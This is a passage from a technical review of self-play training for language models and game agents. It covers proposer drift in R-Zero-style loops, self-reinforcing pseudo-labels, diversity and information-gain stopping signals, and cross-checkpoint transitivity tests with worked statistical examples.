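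A later experiment helps to separate the two explanations. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games, using data from games against one kind of opponent at a time, either a random player, a search program at six strengths, or the model itself. Training on the model's games against itself gave the highest average win rate against four test opponents: a random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

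The untrained model had played all the training games, so its opponent did not improve along with it. The advantage of self-play therefore came from something else, most likely even matches. The untrained model won about half its games against itself, but only 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest. Games against itself gave the most balanced mixture of good and bad moves. When Zhang and colleagues duplicated data from games against the weakest search program to match the quantity, the results got worse. Self-play did better even though some of the other models had trained against the same random player or search program used in the test, which should have helped them.

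### Transfer from games to reasoning

SPIRAL's strongest evidence of progress outside self-play comes from the same eight tests, run after training on all three games. Liu and colleagues compared training by self-play with training to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
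| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

When the experiment was repeated on the smallest model with three random seeds, self-play averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 and imitation averaged 39.6 ± 0.4. Doubling the number of games to imitate did not change the imitation model's average.

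The three base models, which had no instruction training, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while Llama gained only 2.0 and the DeepSeek model 1.4. A base model may gain a lot from learning to write out its reasoning and finish with a clear answer. The *GameSmith* results are consistent with this. On a different set of 13 tests, self-play on SPIRAL's games added 1.9 points to Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation, and between 0.2 and 1.1 points to three other models.

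The transfer also depended on comparing each reward with the average for that game and seat, which SPIRAL does because one seat may have an advantage. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

### A minimum share of fixed opponents

Researchers can also mix fixed opponents into self-play. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) tested this with small neural networks, not language models, that played a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Neither player sees the other's hand, and luck decides many games.

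Most of the agents first learned to copy a set of teachers. In each training run, the agent then played 1.25 million games against fixed opponents and its own past versions, with opponents chosen mainly by prioritised fictitious self-play. A new past version joined the pool every 10,000 games, so past versions came to outnumber the fixed opponents. To counteract this, one training recipe changed a single setting so that 40% of opponent choices were restricted to the fixed opponents.

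The best 20 agents from all the recipes then played each other, with 2,000 games per pair. They also played a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, in text form.

| Training recipe | Agents in the top 20 | Language models' win rate against them | Their win rate against the random player | Their win rate against the rule-based program | Average rank in the top 20 |
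|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied teachers, 40% minimum | 3 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Varied teachers, no minimum | 5 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Teachers from one algorithm (GRPO) | 9 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Teachers from one algorithm (PPO) | 1 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| No teachers | 2 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

The agents trained with the 40% minimum were the hardest for all four outside opponents to beat, but they ranked only 16th, 17th and 20th among the trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own past versions learns to beat strong players that play like it, while fixed opponents prepare it for unfamiliar play. No experiment tested this explanation, for example by varying the minimum.

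A simpler possible explanation is that more practice against weak opponents just taught the agents to beat them more reliably. The outside opponents were weak. Qwen3-30B won 50% of its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. The random player and the rule-based program were also in the training pool of both recipes with varied teachers, so only the language models were new to those agents. A strong outside opponent would help to decide between the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

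Each recipe also used only one random seed. The three agents with the 40% minimum are saved copies from one training run, and the five agents from the otherwise identical recipe come from another. The gap between 7.3% and 14.8% is well beyond chance for these agents, but a second pair of runs might give a different result.

### Counting games or counting opponents

The choice of summary statistic can change which agent looks best. In an earlier round, 50 agents played each other, with 500 games per pair. The agent with the highest Bradley–Terry rating won 58.5% of its games but ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, with 38 out of 49. The agent that beat the most opponents, 47, won only 57.0% of its games. The top-rated agent ranked first because it beat weak opponents by large margins. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest.

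Among the top 20 agents in that round, 15% of groups of three formed a circle in which each agent beat the next. Some of these circles are probably due to chance, since many of the agents were close in strength and 25% of groups would form circles if coin tosses decided the winner of each pair. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about five such pairs at most. An average over several anchors can hide this kind of pattern, so researchers should report the result against each anchor.

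### A lead that comes and goes

Researchers often use a fixed opponent to compare two training methods. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show why such a comparison needs several runs in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*. GuanDan is a Chinese card game in which two teams of two play matches of many rounds. They compared training on an ordinary reward with training that added a reward for raising the team's predicted chance of winning the match. For each of ten random seeds, they trained one agent with each method, starting from the same frozen parent, for eight iterations of 250 matches.

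After some early fluctuation, both methods produced agents that improved against the parent. But in direct matches between the two methods, the leader changed repeatedly. Leads peaked at different iterations for different seeds, and most mid-training leads had disappeared by the end. A researcher who looked at a single seed and stopped at a favourable iteration could have concluded that either method was better. Some of this fluctuation is measurement error, because each comparison used 400 matches and had a margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points.

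Playing more matches between two checkpoints gives a more reliable measure of which is better, but it doesn't show whether the training method would produce a better one again. One checkpoint trained with the extra reward won 57.2% of 2,000 matches against its counterpart, well beyond chance. Over the first five seeds, the extra reward raised the average win rate against the parent by 1.7 points, with a gain in three seeds and a loss in two. Zou and colleagues then trained five more pairs under a plan fixed in advance. The extra reward helped in none of them, and the average win rate was 2.8 points lower. Over all ten seeds, the results are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a slight gain.

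Every agent in the experiment descends from the parent, so the parent is a fixed opponent but not an outside one. In Miconi's terms, the improvement against the parent is evidence of historical progress, not global progress.

### Placing separate runs on one scale

Ratings computed within separate runs are not comparable, because each run has its own opponents. Testing agents from both runs against a shared opponent can put their ratings on the same scale. If an agent from one run wins 64% of its games against that opponent and an agent from another run wins 50%, the first agent rates 100 points higher. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the first would win 64% of its games against the second, even if the two never play each other.

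In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) used this method for self-play in simulated badminton. For each of five random seeds, an agent trained for 3 million steps, mostly against recent versions of itself. Training then split into two branches. One continued in the same way, while the other drew most of its opponents from a wider range of past versions. Ding fitted a single set of ratings to the results from matches within each branch and matches against a shared pool of saved agents.

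The branch that kept playing recent versions levelled off at around 3 million steps. The other branch kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Someone who followed only the first branch might have concluded that the network had reached its limit, but changing its opponents was enough for it to improve further.

The common scale is valid only if one number can describe each agent's strength. If an agent happens to exploit several of the shared opponents, its rating will overstate how well it would do against an agent from another run. The results from one of Ding's runs contain such irregularities, with some later checkpoints doing badly against particular older styles. Each pairing also consisted of 200 rallies, so win rates near 50% have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Ding therefore relies only on large, lasting gaps between the ratings. A sample of direct matches between the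 runs would test the ratings' predictions.

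## Records of training runs: how the problem writer drifts

Researchers can track a proposer and a solver, which play no matches that could give them ratings, by saving the problems from every round and testing the solver after each one. R-Zero's standard run lasts three rounds, but several groups have since run it, or close variants, for longer. Li and colleagues, who developed R-Diverse, and Dineen and colleagues each ran R-Zero for five rounds. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a variant with a stricter data gate for seven rounds in *Learning What to Practice*, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for fifteen in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*.

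| Run | Model size (billions of parameters) | Untrained | Earlier score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 42.6 | 49.1 (round 3) | 42.9 (round 5) |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 49.2 | 54.7 (round 3) | 53.1 (round 5) |
| Dineen and colleagues | 4 | 30.1 | – | 38.3 (round 5) |
| Dineen and colleagues | 8 | 38.9 | – | 39.4 (round 5) |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 | 63.4 | 69.5 (round 3) | 68.0 (round 7) |
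| Wang and colleagues | 4 | – | 48.7 (round 9) | 44.3 (round 15) |

Each group used its own mathematics tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model lost nearly everything it had gained, while the larger one kept most of its gain. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the smaller model finished eight points above its untrained score, and the larger one had barely improved by the end.

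One reason for the disagreement may be that a round is not a standard amount of training. Li and colleagues trained the solver for up to 15 updates per round with a batch size of 128, while Dineen and colleagues used up to 20 updates with a batch size of 8, which is about a twelfth as much data. Dineen and colleagues also trained the solver to match the proposer's answer, whereas R-Zero uses the solver's majority answer. A statement such as "R-Zero declines after round three" therefore describes only one setup.

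### Old problems in new words

In Li and colleagues' R-Zero runs, new questions grew more similar to those from earlier rounds even as the repetition penalty fell. The penalty is based only on wording, while their similarity measure compares the methods needed to solve the questions.

To compare solution methods, a coding model writes a short Python function to solve each question. The function uses generic variable names and takes the question's numbers as inputs, which removes most of the story. Another model converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and similar functions get similar embeddings. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, but both can be solved with a pair of equations with two unknowns.

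Questions within the same round also became more alike by this measure. Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4o each new question with its three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

This is the most direct record so far of problem types recurring in a self-play run, though the figures may overstate the repetition. GPT-4o was told to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The collection of earlier questions also grows every round, so a close match becomes easier to find even if the proposer keeps writing the same mix of questions. That growth alone can't explain the rise in duplicates, because in R-Diverse the collection grew too and the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

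Whether the proposer was cycling is less clear. Both measures compare a new question with all the earlier rounds together, so they rise whether the proposer returns to a topic it had left or stays on one topic. The growing repetition within rounds fits staying on one topic at least as well. Comparing the rounds in pairs would help distinguish the two, since a cycling proposer's round 5 questions might resemble those of round 2 more than those of round 4.

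R-Diverse adds a memory bank of question embeddings from earlier rounds. A new question loses reward if its similarity to the closest stored question exceeds 0.5, or if its average similarity to the whole bank exceeds 0.25. The penalty is half of each excess. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 therefore loses 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, compared with a maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

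With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 after five rounds, compared with 42.9 for R-Zero. Removing only the memory bank lowered the score to 49.6, and removing only the comparison of methods lowered it to 50.5. Either change on its own prevented most of the decline, so these results don't show that the return of old questions was the cause.

Li and colleagues describe R-Diverse's improvement as steady, but that description depends partly on one small test. The seven-test average rose from 50.7 to 51.6 between rounds 3 and 4, while the score on the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 questions, jumped from 6 to 16. The average of the other six tests fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. A 10-point change on one test moves the seven-test average by only about 1.4 points, so it could not account for R-Zero's six-point fall. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Diverse for fifteen rounds,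 its score peaked at 49.9 in round 8 and ended at 45.5.

Reading the questions shows that the proposer was writing impossible ones from the first round, a fault that none of these measures can detect. Li and colleagues present a series of number theory questions from R-Zero as examples of growing complexity. The round 1 question asks for the smallest number whose square has twice as many divisors as the number itself. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The round 2 question lists several demanding conditions, all of which the number 1 satisfies. The round 5 question is more elaborate than the round 1 question, but it has no answer either. It asks for a number n such that dividing a certain quantity by any divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, but 1 is always a divisor and leaves a remainder of 0.

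### Variety that stops growing after one round

Dineen and colleagues found that their proposer changed most between rounds 1 and 2. The average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in the 4-billion-parameter run and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the 8-billion-parameter run. Most of the questions had become too easy to pass the data gate, which rejects questions with agreement above 0.7. By round 5, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions fell in the accepted range. One of that proposer's questions asks how many batches a girl must bake to make 60 cookies if she can bake 60 at a time.

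The paper's reward formula gives no reward for questions this easy, so this does not quite fit the earlier definition of proposer drift. Part of the jump may come from the solver, because training makes its answers more uniform, and even unchanged questions would then produce more agreement.

Self-BLEU, the usual measure of variety, counts overlapping words and phrases, and it stayed flat throughout. So did a novelty rate based on embeddings, which counts the questions that are far from every question in earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues similarly found that four common signals, including Self-BLEU and the variance of the rewards, fluctuated without any clear warning while the solver's accuracy fell.

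The Vendi score was more informative. It estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, so a set of four unrelated questions, each repeated 25 times, would score 4. The table compares ordinary training with vocabulary dropout, Dineen and colleagues' proposed remedy. For each batch, vocabulary dropout bans a new random selection of tokens, the word fragments from which the proposer builds its text, so the proposer can't rely on a fixed template.

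| Model and share of tokens banned | Vendi score, round 1 | Vendi score, rounds 1–5 combined | Solver's test score after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, none | 44.6 | 52.1 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion, 25% | 61.5 | 70.2 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion, none | 40.0 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| 8 billion, 25% | 51.1 | 57.2 | 43.8 |

In the larger model's ordinary run, the questions from all five rounds together were hardly more varied than those from round 1 alone. If the proposer had been cycling through topics, such as algebra, geometry and counting, variety would have grown until it had covered them all. It therefore seems more likely that the proposer kept writing a similar range of questions in every round.

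Greater variety did not always help. For the smaller model, the 25% ban raised the combined Vendi score by about a third, but the solver finished 1.8 points below the one with ordinary training. A 15% ban gave 39.3, one point above ordinary training. These differences are small for an average that includes tests of 30 and 40 questions, even over three runs. If the errors on the six tests are independent, the 1.8-point loss is about 1.5 standard errors, and the larger model's 4.4-point gain is about 2.6. More varied questions may therefore give the solver more to learn from, but measuring the Vendi score can't replace testing the solver.

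Variety in wording can also rise simply because questions get longer. In Wei and colleagues' run, the average question grew from 46 words to 169. The variety of word pairs recovered only once the questions had become much longer, and one example question in the paper gained a story but no new mathematical condition. The solver's score peaked in round 3 and then slowly fell. The proposer in this run padded its questions, while Dineen and colleagues' proposer made them too easy, although both systems used R-Zero's reward for difficulty. Loops with a verifier have drifted toward convoluted theorems or trivial programs, as the section on controlled experiments describes.

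### Wrong labels that reinforce themselves

As the problems change, the answers that the solver learns from, called pseudo-labels, become less reliable. Wei and colleagues found that pseudo-label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. It fell similarly in Huang and colleagues' original run, from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Wei and colleagues' reference answers are more trustworthy because people checked every one.

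Both groups used new questions in each round, so the decline reflects both harder questions and changes in the solver. Wei and colleagues partly separated the two by having differently trained solvers label the same 200 questions. On the round 5 set, the solver from ordinary training labeled 65% correctly, while solvers from two improved versions of the loop labeled 72% and 75% correctly. Some of the errors therefore depend on how the solver was trained. With only 200 questions, the three-point gap between the improved versions is too small to mean much.

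A wrong label can be self-reinforcing. Suppose a solver gives the same wrong answer to a question in 50% of its attempts and the right answer in 30%.

1. The wrong answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label.
2. Attempts with the wrong answer earn 1, and those with the right answer earn 0. The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.
3. The next time a similar question appears, the wrong answer might come up in 75% of attempts and the right one in 10%. The training log records more agreement, which looks like learning.
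4. The data gate now rejects the question as too easy, so further training on it is unlikely to correct the mistake.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains this effect mathematically for an idealised loop. It assumes that the solver's parameters stay close to their starting point and that its initial most likely answer to each question is clearly more likely than any other. Under these and some more technical conditions, training makes the solver more certain of that initial answer, whether it is right or wrong. If single attempts are right 55% of the time and the majority vote is right on 70% of questions, training can raise the solver's accuracy toward 70%, but it also makes the mistakes on the other 30% more consistent. This would explain quick early gains followed by a plateau, though real training runs may not meet the conditions.

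Wei and colleagues' remedy, DiagEvo, is meant to improve both the labels and the questions. Its data gate keeps a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With twelve attempts, a 6–3 split passes and a 6–4 split does not. This removes ambiguous questions on which the solver's answers divide evenly between two readings. But the proposer still gets the highest reward for an even split, so it is rewarded for writing questions that the gate discards.

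To guide the proposer, a separate language model compares a failed attempt with one that matches the pseudo-label. It finds the first step where they differ and describes the cause in general terms, for example "does not check whether a solution is valid in the original equation". The proposer then writes new questions that target this weakness. Once the solver's average agreement on such questions reaches 70%, the system marks the weakness as mastered and stops targeting it directly. In one case agreement rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%.

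With the record of weaknesses, the 8-billion-parameter solver reached an average of 72.3 in round 5 and slipped to 71.4 by round 7, compared with a peak of 69.5 without the record. The record of mastered weaknesses has the same limitation as the pseudo-labels, because a solver that consistently makes the same mistake also reaches high agreement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can pass their gate.

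A loop can also improve its solver with very poor labels. In Dineen and colleagues' ordinary run with the smaller model, the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell from 76% to 38% between rounds 1 and 2 and stayed near that level. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers correct for fewer than a third of the round 5 questions that passed the gate. The solver still finished well above its untrained score. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict the solver's progress, though it is still worth recording.

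### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues propose a warning signal called learnable information gain, which needs neither correct answers nor a held-out test. They compute it as follows.

1. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. It has 160 million parameters and starts afresh every time.
2. They measure how hard the small model finds it to predict the text of the next round, as an average cost per token.
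3. They subtract the average cost of the text it was trained on. If the new text costs 0.95 and the old text 0.80, the gain is 0.15.
4. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

If the small model matched the earlier round perfectly, the gain would equal KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old). The KL term measures how far the new round's distribution of text is from the old round's, and H measures how varied each round's text is. Two rounds with the same distribution give a gain of exactly zero even if the small model is imperfect, because its errors affect its loss on both rounds equally.

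Wang and colleagues tested the signal on six methods, each trained for fifteen rounds. In every run, the gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before the solver's accuracy peaked. The next table compares the checkpoints that different stopping rules would have selected, with the round in brackets. The "basic loop" does not select questions in any special way.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Information gain | Held-out accuracy | No early stop |
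|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 (15) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 48.1 (8) | 41.6 (15) |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 48.6 (10) | 44.3 (15) |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 49.6 (9) | 45.5 (15) |
| Average of all six | 47.2 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 39.0 |

Stopping by information gain avoided most of the loss. Stopping after two rounds without improvement in held-out accuracy, and keeping the best checkpoint, did slightly better, so information gain is mainly useful where no suitable test exists. Because all six runs eventually declined, the comparison can't show how often information gain would stop a run that would have kept improving. It also doesn't include the simplest alternative, a fixed stop at around round 7.

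The signal misses cycling because it compares each round only with the one before. Suppose a proposer alternates between algebra and geometry. Each round's problems are unfamiliar to a small model trained only on the previous round, so the gain stays high even though nothing new has appeared since round 2. Training the small model on all earlier rounds would reduce this problem, much as R-Diverse's memory bank does.

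Unfamiliar text may also be useless. Random characters would be very hard to predict and would produce a large gain, even though they contain nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues checked that differences in length and formatting did not drive their results. After they corrected for both, the stopping round stayed the same in 93% of trials. But they did not test whether the signal separates harder questions from pointlessly strange ones. A low gain is therefore better evidence that a loop has run out of new material than a high gain is evidence that the solver is still learning.

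### Why the scores fall

Logs like these can show when and how the problems changed, but the problems, the labels and the solver all change together, so a log can't show which of them caused a decline. Wrong pseudo-labels, though, can't explain the fall in accuracy from 43% to 29% in Wang and colleagues' basic loop, because that loop marked answers against the true ones. The solver was also losing ways to solve problems, not just becoming less consistent. The share of test problems that it got right at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

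A narrow set of questions can still be useful for training. By round 5 of the larger model's ordinary run, the proposer's questions had become easy and repetitive, according to the log. Dineen and colleagues kept only the round 5 questions whose answers matched GPT-5-mini's and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. Its average score rose from 30.1 to 38.2. Using questions from the run with vocabulary dropout instead raised it to 41.3.

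But an untrained model has the most to gain from any reasonable practice, and the experiment included no questions from round 1. A stricter experiment would apply the direct test for drift to the round 4 solver, using equal numbers of early and late questions, all with verified answers. If neither set helped much, the limit would more likely be the solver.

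## Comparing every checkpoint with every other

To separate changes in the solver from changes in the problems, researchers can give every saved solver the problems from every round, much as a master tournament matches every predator with every prey. The results form a cross-checkpoint matrix, with one row for each solver and one column for each round's problems.

### The transitivity test

A transitivity test checks whether a single scale can order all the rounds. It works as follows.

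1. After each round, the researcher saves the solver and has the proposer write a few hundred extra problems. No solver trains on these, because it could then score well by remembering the answers.
2. A source outside the loop supplies the answers, and the researcher removes problems that have no single right answer.
3. Every solver attempts every set of problems under the same conditions.
4. The researcher fits one ability to each solver and one difficulty to each set, so that logit(accuracy) = ability − difficulty. The logit is another name for the log-odds.
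5. The researcher compares the fitted accuracies with the measured ones.

If the differences are no larger than sampling error, the table is compatible with a single scale. Systematic misfit means that no single scale orders the rounds, as with the cyclic part of a table of game results. Five solvers and five sets give 25 accuracies, but the formula has only nine free parameters, because adding the same amount to all five abilities and all five difficulties doesn't change its predictions. The table can therefore depart from the formula in 16 independent ways, compared with only one for two solvers and two sets.

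In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula, called the Rasch model, to results from 19 language models that each wrote 30 problems and attempted all the other models' problems. The models did not train during the experiment. GPT-5.4, one of the 19, checked every problem that at least one model got wrong and removed 11 of the 570 as faulty. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, Xu and colleagues fixed one model's rating at 1500. About 39% of the remaining problems did not help rank the solvers, because every solver got them right.

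They also estimated a difficulty for each problem, which avoids a false alarm that using one difficulty per set can cause. Suppose every problem in one set has difficulty 0, while another set contains equal numbers at −4 and +4. A solver of ability 0 scores 50% on both. A solver of ability 1 scores 73% on the first set but only 52% on the second, where the problems are too easy or too hard to separate the two solvers well. One difficulty per set cannot fit these scores, even though every problem obeys the formula. The stronger solver still scores higher on both sets, so a reversal, in which each solver is better on a different set, is stronger evidence against a single scale than unequal gains are.

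Removing faulty problems matters because they lower a solver's score just as difficult ones do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each round of an R-Zero run. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. If a solver always got 60% of the valid questions right and none of the invalid ones, its score would fall from 46% to 24%, and the fitted difficulty would rise by a full step. Removing the invalid questions would leave only 79 of the 200 in round 5, which would raise the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

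In *The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark where language models duel by setting each other puzzles, three outside solvers attempted the puzzles of 18 proposers. The solvers' overall success rates ranged from 57% to 81%, but their failure rates put the proposers in nearly the same order as the duels had, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. The difficulty of a proposer's puzzles therefore depended little on who was solving them. Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between proposers, though, so they are a looser check than fitting the formula.

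### What different histories look like

| History | One set, successive solvers | One solver, successive sets | Fit to a single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on harder problems | Scores rise on every set | Scores fall | Good |
| Forgetting | Scores on old sets fall while scores on new sets rise | Later solvers do unusually badly on old sets | Poor |
| Return to old problem types | Scores fall, then recover when the type returns | Scores rise and fall with the type | Poor if the solver forgets in between |
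| Difficulty inflation | Scores stay flat | Scores fall | Good |

Progress and difficulty inflation both fit a single scale, so a good fit is evidence of progress only if the fitted abilities also rise.

A return to old problem types is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose the proposer alternates between algebra and geometry, and each solver scores 70% on the type it has just practised and 50% on the other. All solvers then have about the same average score, and all sets do too, so the formula predicts about 60% everywhere. The real table is a checkerboard of 70s and 50s. If the solver forgets nothing between visits to a type, the checkerboard disappears, but the third set is still no harder than the first. Such a table could help show whether the recurring questions that Li and colleagues found while developing R-Diverse came from a proposer that was cycling or one that stayed on the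 same topics.

In a large table, a single cell that departs from the fit is weak evidence. In Ding's matrix for simulated badminton, each checkpoint played 30 opponents, so one or two results per row should fall outside their 95% margins of error by chance alone. A block of neighbouring cells that all depart in the same direction is better evidence.

### A worked example with two rounds

Suppose solver 1 scores 60% on set 1 and 40% on set 2, while solver 2 scores 50% and 60%. The table compares these results with the closest fit.

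| | Set 1, measured | Set 1, fitted | Set 2, measured | Set 2, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 60% | 52.5% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Solver 2 | 50% | 57.5% | 60% | 52.5% |

In the fit, solver 2 is stronger than solver 1 and set 2 is harder than set 1, each by 0.20 on the log-odds scale. This looks like modest progress, but the fit is off by about 7.5 points in every cell.

From solver 1 to solver 2, the log-odds rise by 0.81 on set 2 and fall by 0.41 on set 1. The difference between these changes, 0.81 − (−0.41) = 1.22, is the interaction. It measures the misfit and would be zero if the formula held exactly. With 200 problems per set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 0.14 in log-odds. The interaction combines four independent cells, so its standard error is 0.29. The interaction is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

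The reversal is less certain. Solver 2's gain of 20 points on set 2 is about four standard errors, but its loss of 10 points on set 1 is only about two. If that loss were due to chance, solver 2 could be the stronger solver overall, and the sets could differ in how much difficulty varies within them.

A paired comparison can settle this without new problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between two models' scores on each question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Suppose both solvers solve 90 of the problems in set 1, solver 1 alone solves another 30, and solver 2 alone solves another 10. The loss is still 10 points, but its standard error falls from 5.0 points to 3.1.

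Similar questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from round 5 of their R-Zero run. If 200 questions come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of one accuracy rises from 3.5 points to 6.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error that accounts for this correlation.

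The model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the results on each question over several neighbouring checkpoints, five in the paper's example, can reduce prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged because the questions stay the same.

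If the paired comparison confirms the loss, solver 2 has gained on set 2 and lost on set 1. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the run is cycling. If solver 3 recovered on set 1 and got worse on set 2, that would suggest a cycle, and a fourth round could show whether the pattern repeats. If solver 3's score on set 1 stayed at 50% or fell further, lasting forgetting would be more likely.

### Applying the test to R-Zero and SPICE

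Huang and colleagues published enough results for a small test of R-Zero. They tried the untrained model and every round's solver on the same three sets of 200 questions, one set from each round.

| Solver | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Round 2 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Round 3 | 61.0% | 53.5% | 50.5% |

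In the fitted formula, the three trained solvers are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.28 above the untrained model, and the questions from rounds 2 and 3 are 0.15 and 0.39 harder than those from round 1. The misfit is no larger than chance would produce if the cells were independent, so the table is compatible with a single scale.

But it is too imprecise to show steady progress. The round 3 solver leads the round 1 solver by only 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.12. Training raised scores on the round 1 questions by 9 to 13 points but changed scores on the round 2 questions by no more than one point. That difference is about two standard errors, so it might be real. A paired analysis of the individual answers could help determine whether it is.

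*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested one row and one column of such a table. One model acts as proposer, writing questions from a document, and then as solver, answering them without seeing the document. The solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of the step 200 proposer's questions correctly, but 35% of those from the latest proposers, up to step 640. Later solvers improved from 55% to 85% on the step 200 proposer's questions. In log-odds, question difficulty rose by 0.82 and solver ability by 1.53.

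Both changes are in the direction expected from progress, but the formula always fits one row and one column exactly, so only the other cells can reveal a misfit. If a single scale holds, the latest solver should get about 71% of the latest proposer's questions right. A much lower score would mean that the solver's gains on old questions did not carry over fully to new ones.

### A proposer that aims at a moving target

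*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) argues that loops like R-Zero are unstable because the proposer adjusts its questions to a solver that then changes. It illustrates this with a toy model in which the solver has one ability, each question has one difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them, as in the transitivity test. The proposer gets the highest reward when this chance is 50%.

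Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.4.

1. The solver gets 40% of the questions right. They are slightly too hard, so the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.3.
2. The solver trains, and its ability rises to 1.
3. The new solver would have got 65% of the old questions right, and it gets 67% of the new ones right. The proposer's step has taken it further from 50%.

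*DARC* proves that a small enough step always backfires in this way if the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities. The same happens in reverse when the solver gets worse.

This condition holds only for a narrow range of question difficulties. If the questions in the example had difficulty 1.5, making them easier would still be right after the solver improved. If they had difficulty −0.5, making them harder would be right both before and after the improvement.

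The theorem also covers only one step. In the toy model, if the solver keeps improving and the proposer takes small steps, the reversal can happen only once. After that, the questions are below the solver's level, so the proposer keeps making them harder but stays behind the solver. Repeated reversals would require a proposer that overshoots its target or a solver that sometimes gets worse.

In practice, the challenger and solver take turns training in blocks of several steps. The R-Zero variant in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* trains the challenger for five steps and the solver for ten, because a single update barely changes the solver's ability. The solver is frozen during the challenger's block, so the challenger's direction cannot become outdated until that block ends. The relevant change in ability is therefore the solver's gain over its whole block.

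The toy model also uses a reward that measures correctness, whereas R-Zero's reward measures agreement with the majority answer. A change in the solver's ability may therefore move R-Zero's reward much less than the toy model predicts, or in the opposite direction.

A researcher could test the theorem directly by saving the proposer before and after its update and measuring both versions' rewards with the new solver. If the theorem describes the real loop, the older version should sometimes earn more.

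### Fan and colleagues' R-Zero run

Fan and colleagues instead looked for signs of instability in a cross-checkpoint matrix. They reproduced R-Zero for at least five rounds, tested the solvers on the questions from different rounds, and graded the answers against those of DeepSeek-3.2, an outside model. They expected that in a stable run, later questions would be harder for every solver and later solvers would do better on every set of questions.

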